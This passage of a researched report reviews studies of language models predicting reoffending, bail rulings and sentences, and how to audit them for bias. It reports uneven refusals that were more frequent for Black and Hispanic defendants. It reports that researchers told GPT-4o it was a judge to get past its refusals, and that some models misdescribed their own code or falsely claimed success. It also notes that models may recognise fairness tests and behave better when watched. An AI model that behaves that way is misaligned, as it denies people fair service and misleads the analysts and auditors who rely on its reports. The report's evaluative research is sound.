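One explanation is that the language models learned from human writing and so make human-like judgments. Another is that the models and the workers were given the same short description, while COMPAS uses a long questionnaire. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

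When the researchers added the COMPAS score, the workers' prediction or both to the prompt, the models became more accurate and predicted reoffending less often, sometimes less often than defendants actually reoffended. COMPAS scores helped more than the workers' predictions. With this information, the models beat the workers for white and Hispanic defendants, but not for Black defendants. A court would also want to know whether the language model combined these sources better than a simple formula could. Tan and colleagues had already found that statistically combining human predictions with COMPAS scores barely improved on the human predictions and case facts alone.

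Mallari and colleagues also added photographs to the prompts for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The photos came from a research database and showed other people who matched the defendants' demographics, so they carried no new information about risk. Yet the models generally predicted less reoffending and became more accurate. A placeholder image and randomly chosen faces had similar effects, so the researchers concluded that the presence of an image mattered more than what it showed.

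In the prompts with images, the researchers also told the model that it was a judge, because GPT-4o otherwise refused most of these requests. The prompts without images did not include this instruction, so the change in predictions could have come from the instruction, the image or both. In each case, something irrelevant to the defendant's risk changed the predictions.

Finally, they told the models that discrimination was illegal and that they should ignore race and other protected characteristics. These instructions had worked well on Anthropic's Claude in an earlier study. With GPT-4o, accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama 3.2 became less accurate because it predicted reoffending far less often. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants. Refusals also became more common and were more frequent for Black and Hispanic defendants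 than for white ones. A court could not assume that an instruction tested on one model would have the same effect on another.

### A simulated trial and a ranking by pairs

Two studies from 2026 tried more elaborate methods. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) had language models act out a short trial to make each prediction. In one role the model argued that the person would be arrested again, in another it argued the opposite, and in a third it acted as the judge. Each side gave an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing argument. The judge recorded a prediction and a confidence level after each round, then gave a verdict.

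The data covered 1,412 young adults from a national survey that began in 1997, with 27 facts about each, including education, family, drug use and criminal history. The outcome to predict was a new arrest within three years, and 28 percent of the group had one. The researchers compared 16 small open models with standard statistical methods.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "no" for everyone | 0.72 |
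| Best language model with a single prompt | 0.77 |
| Best language model with the simulated trial | 0.76 |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 0.76 |

The simulated trial required more than ten times as much text as a single prompt and was no more accurate. None of these methods clearly beat answering "no" every time. Each model was tested on 150 cases with a single prompt (a margin of error of about seven percentage points) and 100 in the simulated trial (about eight points). The table also shows the best of many models, and one of them is likely to have done well by luck.

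Chun and colleagues argue that the simulated trial made performance more consistent across models and produced a full transcript that people can inspect. An auditor reading it might notice, for example, that the model repeatedly cited a defendant's drug use. But the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy, and the researchers warn that the arguments may be plausible without being the real reasons for a prediction.

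*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) examines whether a language model's predictions can help researchers measure a treatment's effect more precisely. One of its datasets covers 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington, DC, and records whether each was arrested again within four years.

When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about each defendant separately, it predicted that none of the 1,003 would reoffend. They therefore showed it two defendants at a time and asked which was more likely to reoffend. A defendant's score was the share of these comparisons in which the model picked them. To limit the number of questions, the researchers divided the defendants into groups of about 100 with similar predicted risk and compared them only within a group. The model was slightly more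 likely to pick whichever person came first, so they asked about each pair in both orders. The nearly 100,000 questions cost only $6 in total.

The language model's score did not add statistically significant predictive power to a standard model given the same facts. The language model's short explanations suggest that this was because it relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, which usually predict reoffending but did not in this group. Age was the best predictor, but a weak one.

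Lowe and colleagues had more success in another part of the study, where GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts of scientific papers and judged which would get more citations. For one journal, adding its judgments improved precision about as much as increasing the sample by nearly half. The model helped most when it had text that an ordinary formula could not use.

### Would a newer model do better?

There is a reasonable case that it would, because many of the failures above look like faults of early models, such as predicting the same outcome for everyone or granting bail because a record got worse. AI forecasting has also improved quickly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down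 from 20 in spring 2025.

But forecasting a public event differs from using nine facts to predict what a defendant will do, because a forecaster can look for news, past examples and expert opinion on each question. A model given only the PSA inputs cannot check whether the defendant has a reliable lift to court.

The inputs also limit how accurate any method can be. If two defendants have identical facts, a method that uses only those facts must give them the same risk. Its best possible estimate is the true rate among everyone with those facts. In the first section's invented table of 1,000 defendants, a method that used only each person's group (low, medium or high) could not get an AUC above about 0.68 or be right about more than 70 percent of people, however sophisticated it was.

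The PSA inputs are almost as coarse. Its nine facts, as the formula records them, can combine in only about 1,400 ways. The developers had about 750,000 cases, or more than 500 per combination on average. For the common combinations, a statistician could estimate the true risk by counting, and a language model would not improve the estimate. A language model might help with rare combinations or in a small county with few past cases, where general knowledge could make up for missing data.

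The results so far fit this explanation. On the COMPAS data, online workers, a formula with two facts, COMPAS and several language models were all between 60% and 70% accurate. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) also describes a 2023 study in which simple models, some short enough to fit on a page, predicted as well as complex ones on data from Florida and Kentucky. Those models predicted poorly in a new jurisdiction without being retrained on local data. Every method so far may have missed the same pattern, but that seems less likely each time a new method gets a similar result.

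This limit applies only to the facts in the prompt. The PSA records whether someone is under 23, while software in the New Mexico study got more predictive value from age in years. A language model given exact ages, dates and charges could therefore beat the PSA, but so could an ordinary statistical model given the same details. The language model's more distinctive advantage is that it can read text.

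### Test data that the models may have seen

A newer model could also appear more accurate because its training text included the outcomes it is asked to predict. The COMPAS data file that ProPublica published shows whether each defendant was arrested again, and some language models can reproduce parts of well-known data files from their training text.

*Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes a check for this called the header test. The tester gives the model the first few lines of a data file, stopping in the middle of a row, and asks it to continue. In one example with a widely used census file, the model completed the row and went on to list more people, with their ages, jobs and incomes.

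Even a little memorisation could distort a comparison. Suppose a model has memorised the outcomes of 10 percent of defendants and predicts the rest with 65 percent accuracy. Its overall accuracy would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.65, or 68.5 percent. This 3.5-point gain is larger than the average gap between COMPAS and the models that Mallari and colleagues tested. The older models' accuracy on the COMPAS data was low enough that they probably memorised few outcomes, if any, but larger models may have memorised more.

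Lowe and colleagues are particularly concerned about models memorising highly publicised datasets. They doubt that memorisation affected their own reoffending results, since the model's predictions did not help. The Dane County data are now public, so current models may have memorised them too, and anyone who repeats the Llama 3 test with a current model should run the header test first.

The safest approach would be to record a model's predictions for people released this month and wait to see what they do. In the New Mexico study, the average pretrial period was under four months, so a court could have its first results within six months.

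## Language models that read case files or build the risk model

A language model that sees only the PSA's nine facts cannot do much better than a good formula that uses the same facts. Language models may be more useful for reading police reports and other text that a points table cannot use, predicting how a judge would rule, or writing the code for a statistical risk tool. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, researchers in India have trained models to predict bail rulings fairly accurately, but learning how judges rule does not teach a model how defendants behave after release.

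### Reading reports and records

A police report may mention a gun, an injury or a threat that the charge does not reveal. In Dane County, for example, the local definition of violence excludes firing a gun into a building, but a language model that read the report could still flag the gun. A model could also read the papers from an old out-of-state case when PSA staff cannot tell from the record whether the conviction was for a violent offence.

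No published study appears to have measured how often language models get such facts wrong in US police reports or criminal histories. The closest evidence comes from Indian court judgments. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, wanted to extract the alleged incident, the statutes, the person's past record and other facts from more than 200,000 bail judgments. They first tested several small open models on 100 cases checked by hand. Microsoft's Phi-4 did best, scoring 7.56 out of 10, and the others scored between 6.09 and 6.95. Another language model assigned these scores, which don't show how many facts were wrong.

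The instructions can also create errors. Srivastava and colleagues let the model answer "not provided" for age, but only "no" or "some" for past criminal records. If a judgment did not mention a record, answering "no" would treat missing information as a clean record.

Even small error rates add up over a whole report. If a model reads each of the PSA's nine facts correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right in 63 percent of reports (0.95⁹), and about 37 percent contain at least one mistake. At 99 percent accuracy per fact, about 9 percent do.

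Some of these mistakes would change the recommendation. If the model overlooked the open shoplifting charge against the 23-year-old in the earlier example, his score for new criminal activity would fall from 4 to 2. If it found his one missed court date in two documents and counted it twice, his failure-to-appear score would rise from 4 to 5, and Dane County's matrix would recommend cash bail instead of a signature bond.

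According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), police departments across the US are starting to use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera audio. A language model that summarises one of these drafts for a judge could repeat the drafting model's mistakes and add its own.

Even accurate extraction would help prediction only if the text contained useful information about risk. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that training a model on summaries of outreach workers' notes could improve both accuracy and fairness measures when predicting housing placements. That result may not carry over to police reports, which describe one incident from an officer's point of view, while outreach notes may describe a person's life over months. More information also doesn't always help, as the PSA's developers found with interview answers.

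A court could test this on past cases by fitting one model to the usual facts and another to the same facts plus the arrest report, then comparing their AUCs on later defendants. It would have to use the versions of the reports that existed at the first appearance, because later ones might include what happened after release.

### Predicting bail rulings in India

Most research on bail and text comes from India, where courts publish large numbers of written bail decisions. For *HLDC*, Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) collected 912,568 Hindi documents from district courts in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Nearly a third concerned bail applications. The researchers used software to turn the scanned pages into text and to separate the facts and arguments from the judge's summary and the result. They kept only 176,849 of the 363,003 bail documents they started with, because the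 software failed to divide the rest correctly.

The models read the facts and arguments and predicted whether the judge had granted bail. The best one was right in 82 percent of the test cases, while always answering "granted" would have been right in 62 percent. That model used software to pick out important sentences, then passed them to IndicBERT, a small language model for Indian languages that could not read a long document at once.

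Accuracy was lower in places the model had not seen. When Kapoor and colleagues trained on 44 districts and tested on 17 others, the best model was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for always answering "granted". They suspect that local dialects made generalising harder. Some errors probably came from inconsistent rulings. In two drug cases that differed only slightly in the quantity seized, one person got bail and the other did not.

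*Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (Barman, Roy and colleagues, 2023) later reported 93 percent accuracy on data from 20 of the state's districts. The result may partly reflect a different selection of cases. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) used the corpus to audit models that were also given photographs.

Srivastava and colleagues used 150,430 English-language judgments from five High Courts, leaving out those with too little detail. They gave Phi-4 the extracted facts and asked it to predict the outcome and give reasons for it. They tried to improve the model with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, with or without the text of the relevant statutes. They also tried retrieval, in which software looks up the statutes and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of each combination.

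| Version of Phi-4 | No statutes in the prompt | Statutes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned on case facts | 65% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on case facts and statutes | 79% | 73% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the effect of retrieval is uncertain. The test used 100 cases annotated by legal experts, so the top score of 79 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The differences between 71, 73 and 79 percent could be due to chance.

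The 79 percent is also less impressive than it looks. Across the whole dataset, judges granted 77 percent of regular bail applications and 73 percent of anticipatory ones, which people file when they expect to be arrested. They refused 61 percent of requests to cancel bail. If the 100 test cases were split evenly between these three types, a rule that always predicted a ruling for the accused would have been right about 70 percent of the time.

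A larger model than Phi-4 might do better. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found that the best models of the time matched or beat top human scores on multiple-choice Indian law exams, but none beat the top candidate on long written answers. Phi-4 was much smaller than those models, so its poor results without fine-tuning are weak evidence of how well the strongest models handle Indian law.

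The system covers only cases with one accused person. In the Indian cases with known dates, the median time between arrest and the judgment was 100 days. By then a court has arguments from both sides and often a long file, while a US judge at a first appearance usually has neither.

### When the text gives away the ruling

Judges write their judgments after deciding, so the text may reveal the outcome even if researchers delete the final paragraph. For example, a statement that the applicant "failed to show" a medical need suggests that the judge refused bail. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that many studies "predict" verdicts from text that already contains them.

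Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the problem in 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. The models read short summaries of the facts, written by another language model that had been told to leave out the outcome. Human experts still found language that gave away the result in 26 percent of the test claims.

The researchers then identified 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal outcomes and trained a simple model with and without them. They scored each version by macro-F1. For each outcome (win, loss or other), this measure combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it found. It then averages the three results.

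| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |
| Model using only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
| Model using all common phrases | 62.3 |
| Model trained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |

A model given only the 200 phrases scored higher than the experts, which shows that a high score can be misleading. But removing the phrases barely reduced the full model's score, so Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they check them for leaks.

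This is only partly reassuring, because the list of phrases was unreliable. Two legal reviewers checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73 percent of them. One reviewer agreed with the language model that made the list on 67 percent, and the other on 53 percent. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", appears to be the start of the name of a common wage claim. Other revealing phrases may have stayed in the text. Deleting phrases also cannot correct for the judge's choice of which facts to mention. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which accuracy fell when models read documents written before the ruling, though those documents may also have lacked facts the court later considered.

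Models can do much worse when they aren't shown the ruling. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave nine models the facts of French cases without the ruling and asked them to choose among seven outcomes. Seven of the models scored between 30 and 41 percent, while always picking the most common outcome would have been right 32 percent of the time. Most of these cases came from France's highest court for civil and criminal matters, which reviews points of law, so the facts may have been less informative than in a bail case.

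The Indian results could be inflated in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues removed the judge's summary and the result before testing their models, but the remaining facts came from a document written after the decision. If traces of the ruling remained near the end of the text, a model that read only the last part should have done better than one that read only the first part. It did across all districts (78 percent against 73) but not in unseen districts (62 percent against 65), so the comparison is inconclusive.

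The risk is greater in Srivastava and colleagues' system, because Phi-4 read the whole judgment, including the outcome, when it extracted the facts. Its summary of the incident may have reflected the judge's view of the case. A better test would use the application and police papers available before the hearing.

### Matching the judge and repeating the judge's errors

Even without leaks, a model that predicts rulings well may be bad at predicting conduct. Suppose a judge is allowed to consider only whether defendants will return to court. The judge detains everyone charged with burglary and releases everyone charged with shoplifting, but the people charged with burglary are more likely to return.

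| Charge | People | Ruling | Would miss court if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 400 | Detained | 40 (10%) |
| Shoplifting | 600 | Released | 150 (25%) |

A model trained on these rulings learns to answer "detain" for burglary and "release" for shoplifting, and it matches the judge in all 1,000 cases. But the same answers are wrong for 510 people when used to predict who will miss court. They include 360 detained people who would have attended every date and 150 released people who missed at least one. The model's AUC for missed court dates is 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

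The court could not detect the mistake from its records. It would know that a quarter of the released shoplifters missed court, but not how the people charged with burglary would have behaved, because they were not released. This is the selective labels problem. If the court tested the model against its own past rulings, the model would score 100 percent accuracy.

The AUC of 0.85 that Kapoor and colleagues report for one of their models of Indian bail decisions measures how well the model separates people who got bail from people who did not. It therefore does not show that the model is better than the PSA, whose AUCs are usually between 0.6 and 0.7. In the High Court data, judges granted bail to 84 percent of applicants aged 65 or over and 68 percent of those aged 18 to 30. A model could learn this pattern without any evidence about which group returned to court more often. The judges may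 also have had good reasons unrelated to risk, such as sparing older people the harm of jail.

Predicting rulings could still be useful. If two judges treat similar people differently, a model trained on thousands of cases could show each judge what their colleagues usually do. That might make decisions more consistent, as the PSA printout seems to have done for the type and amount of bail in Dane County. The model's predictions might even be better than individual judges' decisions, if judges' departures from the usual pattern are mostly noise. But the model would also spread any mistake that most judges share. In the example, a new judge who rightly wanted to release people charged with burglary would learn from the model that this was unusual.

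### Why public defenders ignored a sentencing predictor

Predicted rulings are more obviously useful to defence lawyers. A lawyer advising a client on a plea offer needs to know what sentence a judge is likely to give, whether or not the judge is right. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted sentences. The researchers included Megan Stevenson, who had earlier evaluated Kentucky's use of risk scores.

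The defenders had said they were very interested in the software, and it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested three reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help enough to justify the effort. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate than they were. Difficult ethical questions about how to design the algorithm also reduced trust in it.

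A language model that read the whole file might ease the worry about missing information, but it wouldn't fix the other two problems. It could make the ethical questions harder if lawyers couldn't tell which parts of a file had influenced the prediction. The experiment was about sentencing, where a lawyer often has weeks to consult a program. At a five-minute bail hearing, a tool that required an extra step would probably be used even less.

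### Writing the code for a risk tool

A language model can also help build a risk tool without assessing defendants itself. An analyst describes the data, and the model writes code that fits an ordinary statistical formula, which the court can inspect and test like any other. But the code could run without errors and still predict the wrong thing.

Zhang and Coston tested this in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In all three, past decisions had affected the outcomes in the data. Child-welfare hotline staff, for example, need to know which children would be at risk if nobody investigated. Their records include children whom an investigation may have helped, and those children look safer than they would have been without it. A model trained on all the recorded outcomes may therefore give low scores to the children who most need an investigation.

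The same problem is worse in bail data, because a person in jail can hardly miss court or be arrested on the street. Suppose a court has 100 defendants with long records and 100 with short ones.

| | Long record | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 40 | 96 |
| Recorded misconduct | 20 | 24 |
| Misconduct as a share of everyone | 20% | 24% |
| Misconduct as a share of those released | 50% | 25% |

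If the code counts detained people as having had no misconduct, it estimates a risk of 20 percent for the long-record group and 24 percent for the short-record group. The tool would then recommend release more readily for the long-record group, which is the riskier one. Fitting the formula only to released people, as the PSA's developers did, gives 50 and 25 percent.

In Zhang and Coston's notation, *X* is the recorded facts, *Y* is the recorded outcome, and *T* is 1 if the person received the intervention and 0 if not. *Y*(0) is the outcome the person would have had without it. For bail, the intervention would be detention, and the correct approach would be

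E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

The left side is the risk if everyone with those facts were released, and the right side is the rate among those who actually were. The two are equal only if released and detained people with the same recorded facts would behave alike when free. The court must also have released at least some people with each combination of facts. In the burglary example, it had released none of the people with those facts, so no code could recover their risk from the court's records.

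Zhang and Coston tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and five newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Each model answered every version of the prompt 30 times for each dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. Another language model checked whether the code used a valid method, and it agreed with a human check on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. Nobody ran the code. The table shows how often the method was valid.

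| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How decisions affect outcomes, in plain words | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How decisions affect outcomes, in plain words | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

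The newer models could write the right code, but often did not unless the prompt pointed to the problem. Without guidance, 57 percent of their child-welfare responses explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but then used a method that ignored this. Most of those responses warned that the code did not predict what would happen without an investigation, but an analyst who read only the code, or only the predictions, would miss the warning.

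False claims of success were rarer. When the prompt described the setting in plain words, about 8 percent of the older models' responses wrongly claimed to predict the intended outcome or misdescribed their own code. The figure for the newer models was about 0.15 percent.

Analysts may not catch the remaining errors. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 percent of choices, such as which outcome to measure and which people to include.

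The study did not test bail, so these percentages are not estimates for a pretrial tool. Models might do better on bail, because researchers have written a great deal about the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Zhang and Coston suspect that models scored high on employment for a similar reason, since that dataset is famous among researchers who study cause and effect. But an analyst may give the model a file in which a clerk has already entered "no misconduct" for everyone in jail. If the file has no column showing who was released, the model cannot correct for those entries.

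Valid code can also rest on an unchecked assumption. When told to train only on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all the models did so. But only 21 percent of the valid responses from newer models, and 2 percent of those from older ones, named any assumption the method required.

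## Testing language models for bias in release decisions

An auditor can confirm that the PSA does not use race by reading its list of nine facts. A language model has no such list, so the auditor has to test it, usually by changing one detail of a case, such as the defendant's name, and checking whether the answer changes. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a current model on US bail files. The closest studies have conflicting results. One found bias in nearly every model it tested on sentencing Chinese defendants, while another found no reliable effect of race or sex in hiring, lending and medical triage.

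### Why a formula is easier to audit

An auditor can calculate exactly how much each rule in a formula disadvantages a group, such as the New York City tool's rule that subtracts 5 points from people with no address. But any word in the file can affect a language model's answer, including an officer's choice of "fled" over "walked away", and nobody can look up that word's weight. Even with the defendant's race deleted, a name, a neighbourhood or a quotation in dialect may still suggest it.

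The prompt can also affect how accurate a model is for defendants of different races. When Mallari and colleagues told models to ignore race, one became less accurate for Black defendants and more accurate for white ones. An audit therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and the court has to repeat it whenever either changes.

Repeated audits can be expensive. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries needed by choosing the most informative cases to put to the model. On a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, their method estimated the gap between two groups' AUCs to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. The saving was smaller on a commercial model that guessed people's professions (340 queries against 1,748). A bail court would struggle to use this method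 because the method needs the true outcome in every case, which the selective labels problem rules out.

### A counterfactual test for bail

A counterfactual test compares the model's answers only with each other, so it doesn't need data on outcomes. The auditor makes two copies of each case file that differ only in the name, one more common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. The auditor needs several names for each group, because a single name may also suggest age or class.

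A test for name bias should put every name on every file, so that differences between files aren't mistaken for bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports this problem in one of its own side tests, where the Black names had ended up on weaker job applications. Applicants with those names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the gap was 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

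Suppose an auditor submits 400 bail files under both kinds of name and gets these answers.

| | Detain under white name | Release under white name |
|---|---|---|
| Detain under Black name | 90 | 30 |
| Release under Black name | 14 | 266 |

The model detains 120 people under Black names (30 percent) and 104 under white names (26 percent), a gap of 4 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 44 files on which the answers differ, and its standard error is

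√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 400) / 400 = 0.0165,

or 1.65 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.65, which runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. To narrow the margin from 3.2 points to 1, the auditor would need about ten times as many files.

The auditor should also submit identical copies of each file more than once. If the model gives different answers for 9 percent of identical copies, most of the 11 percent of files whose answers changed with the name may have changed at random. But random changes should go in both directions about equally, and these split 30 to 14. The model in this example is therefore both unstable and biased, and a defendant could reasonably object to either problem.

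Most audits make many comparisons, which produces false alarms. With 36 comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, an unbiased model would fail 1.8 of them on average. Each comparison has a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model is unbiased. A common remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k* / 36. If only one result stands out, its p-value has to be below about 0.0014. The gap in the example has a p-value of about 0.015, which is fairly convincing for a single planned test but unconvincing as the smallest of 36.

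A null result means little unless the test could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by adding gaps of known size to the model's rankings. It measured an added gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

The last check is whether the model detects the test, since a model that does might behave better than it would in court. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. Given a list of possible answers, the models picked "fairness test" for 70 percent of the disguised race comparisons, but also for 74 percent of similar comparisons with no racial difference. When the models answered in their own words, the figures were 2 and 5 percent, so the list had apparently prompted the answer.

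Models spot a bias test much more easily when it places otherwise identical files side by side. They described 89 percent of those comparisons as bias tests in their own words, and they ranked the candidates equal every time. They also ranked candidates equal when the files differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so this layout can't reveal a preference. A bail auditor would do better to submit one file at a time, because the models never described that format as a bias test without prompting.

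### No reliable effect of names in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 invented profiles in each of three fields (job applications, credit files and emergency patients) and paired each profile with 40 different names. The models rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four.

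None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The yes-or-no decisions are the most similar to bail decisions. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Ratings slightly favored Black names, which scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. That gap might be real, but it was too small to be significant after the correction.

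The order of the files seemed to affect the rankings at least as much as the names did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or sex, although chance could explain the difference between the two effects. If a court gave a model the morning's full list of defendants at once, whoever came first might have an advantage.

The study did not test bail decisions. A criminal allegation may trigger stereotypes that a credit file does not, and a real police report contains many more clues to race than a name. The models also had to answer with only numbers and, in most cases, without reasoning first. Still, the results suggest that a current model's reaction to a name alone could be very small. If so, a bail audit would need thousands of files to detect it, and would also have to test other clues to race.

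Even a perfect result on a name test would leave the main dispute about risk tools unresolved. The PSA would show a gap of exactly zero on any such test, but a court still has to check its calibration and error rates, and would have to do the same for a language model.

### Sixteen models as sentencing judges

The largest test on criminal cases, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), found much more bias. The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one fact at a time to produce 177,100 versions. They varied 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where a characteristic could legally matter, such as bribery cases when varying the defendant's occupation. They then asked 16 models for a prison term.

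Changing an irrelevant fact altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of cases on average with the temperature at zero. To separate bias from random changes, Hu and colleagues ran a regression for each characteristic, comparing versions of the same case. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 96 comparisons at the 5 percent threshold. Fourteen of the 15 models in this part of the study had significantly more.

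The bias often ran in the same direction as earlier research had found in real courts. When sex made a difference, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. They also tended to give longer sentences to defendants whose official household registration was rural. One of the characteristics that most often led to bias was the "compulsory measure", a category in Chinese law that includes pretrial detention and release on bail. If American models behave similarly, a person's pretrial detention could affect a model's later judgments about the same case.

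The predicted sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by an average of 65 months. For 14 of the 15 models, the size of the error varied significantly with characteristics of the defendant or the case. The more accurate models tended to show more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learn the courts' inequities along with their sentencing patterns. A court that trained a model on past bail rulings would run the same risk.

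Several differences between the studies could explain why Hu and colleagues found bias and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. Hu and colleagues stated each characteristic outright instead of hinting at it with a name. Sentence lengths in months can also show small shifts that yes-or-no answers would hide. Finally, Vohra and Ravikiran looked for individual gaps that survived correction, while Hu and colleagues tested whether the number of significant results exceeded what chance would produce. Many small biases could push the number above that level even if none was large enough to survive correction.

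The age of the models may be another reason. The sentencing study used older models, mostly small or medium-sized ones that did not reason before answering. Newer and larger models in that group were no fairer, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away, but this is weak evidence about models released a year later.

### Dialect and writing style

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known test of dialect bias, published in 2024. Hofmann and colleagues showed models messages in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. The models linked African American English with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy". Larger models and models trained on human feedback were not clearly better, including when they judged employability or criminality.

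*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the same models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt stated their race. An auditor who changed only the stated race would have wrongly concluded that the models were fair.

Kondapally and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) with 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated the African American English versions less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive. The gaps grew when a model was given both versions together, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects. The researchers also trained one model further to give both versions the same score. This reduced some of the gaps when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it rated them side by side. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026)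 found similar prejudice in ten models, which linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words about housing.

The effect may be much smaller when language models decide whether to jail someone than when they rate how polite someone is. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, education levels and social classes. The styles did not include racial dialects. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money. In the main test of 1,000 complaints, the gaps between groups were never more than half a percentage point.

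Yet when Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the decision about money differed 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. If bail decisions behaved similarly, switching 10,000 defendants' files from one style to another would change the total number of releases by at most 50 but change the decision for 260 to 630 people. A fairness audit that reported only group averages would miss nearly all of these changes.

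Some of the rewrites had accidentally changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged important changes in 3.3 percent of it and the other in 11.7 percent. But decisions still varied among the versions that neither model had flagged. Changing relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

Rewriting every complaint in the same plain style removed about 90 percent of GPT-4o-mini's small gaps by education and class. It did not make decisions about individuals more stable, and it reversed two of the gaps in another system. A bail court could instead submit several wordings of each file to the model and have the judge look more closely when the answers differ.

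### Photographs of unrelated people

*Judging by Appearances?* used bail decisions from Uttar Pradesh to test four small models that read both text and images. India has no public dataset that pairs bail cases with photographs of the accused, so the researchers attached photographs of prisoners in Illinois to unrelated Indian cases. The cases, translated into English, involved matters such as cannabis smuggling and cow slaughter.

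The pairing works as a counterfactual test because every case appeared with faces from four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It cannot show whether a photograph helps predict a ruling. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups, although the models denied bail slightly more often when the photograph showed a man.

The models' poor overall performance was more worrying. The table shows how often they matched the Indian courts, first without help and then after two changes, retrieval and fine-tuning. Retrieval added the three most similar past cases to the prompt, and fine-tuning used 12,788 cases with the photographs hidden. The final version also labelled each case with the type of offence.

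| Model | No help | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both | Both, with offence types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42% | 58% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48% | 52% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Idefics3 | 47% | 57% | 57% | 70% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58% | 65% | 66% | 68% | 69% |

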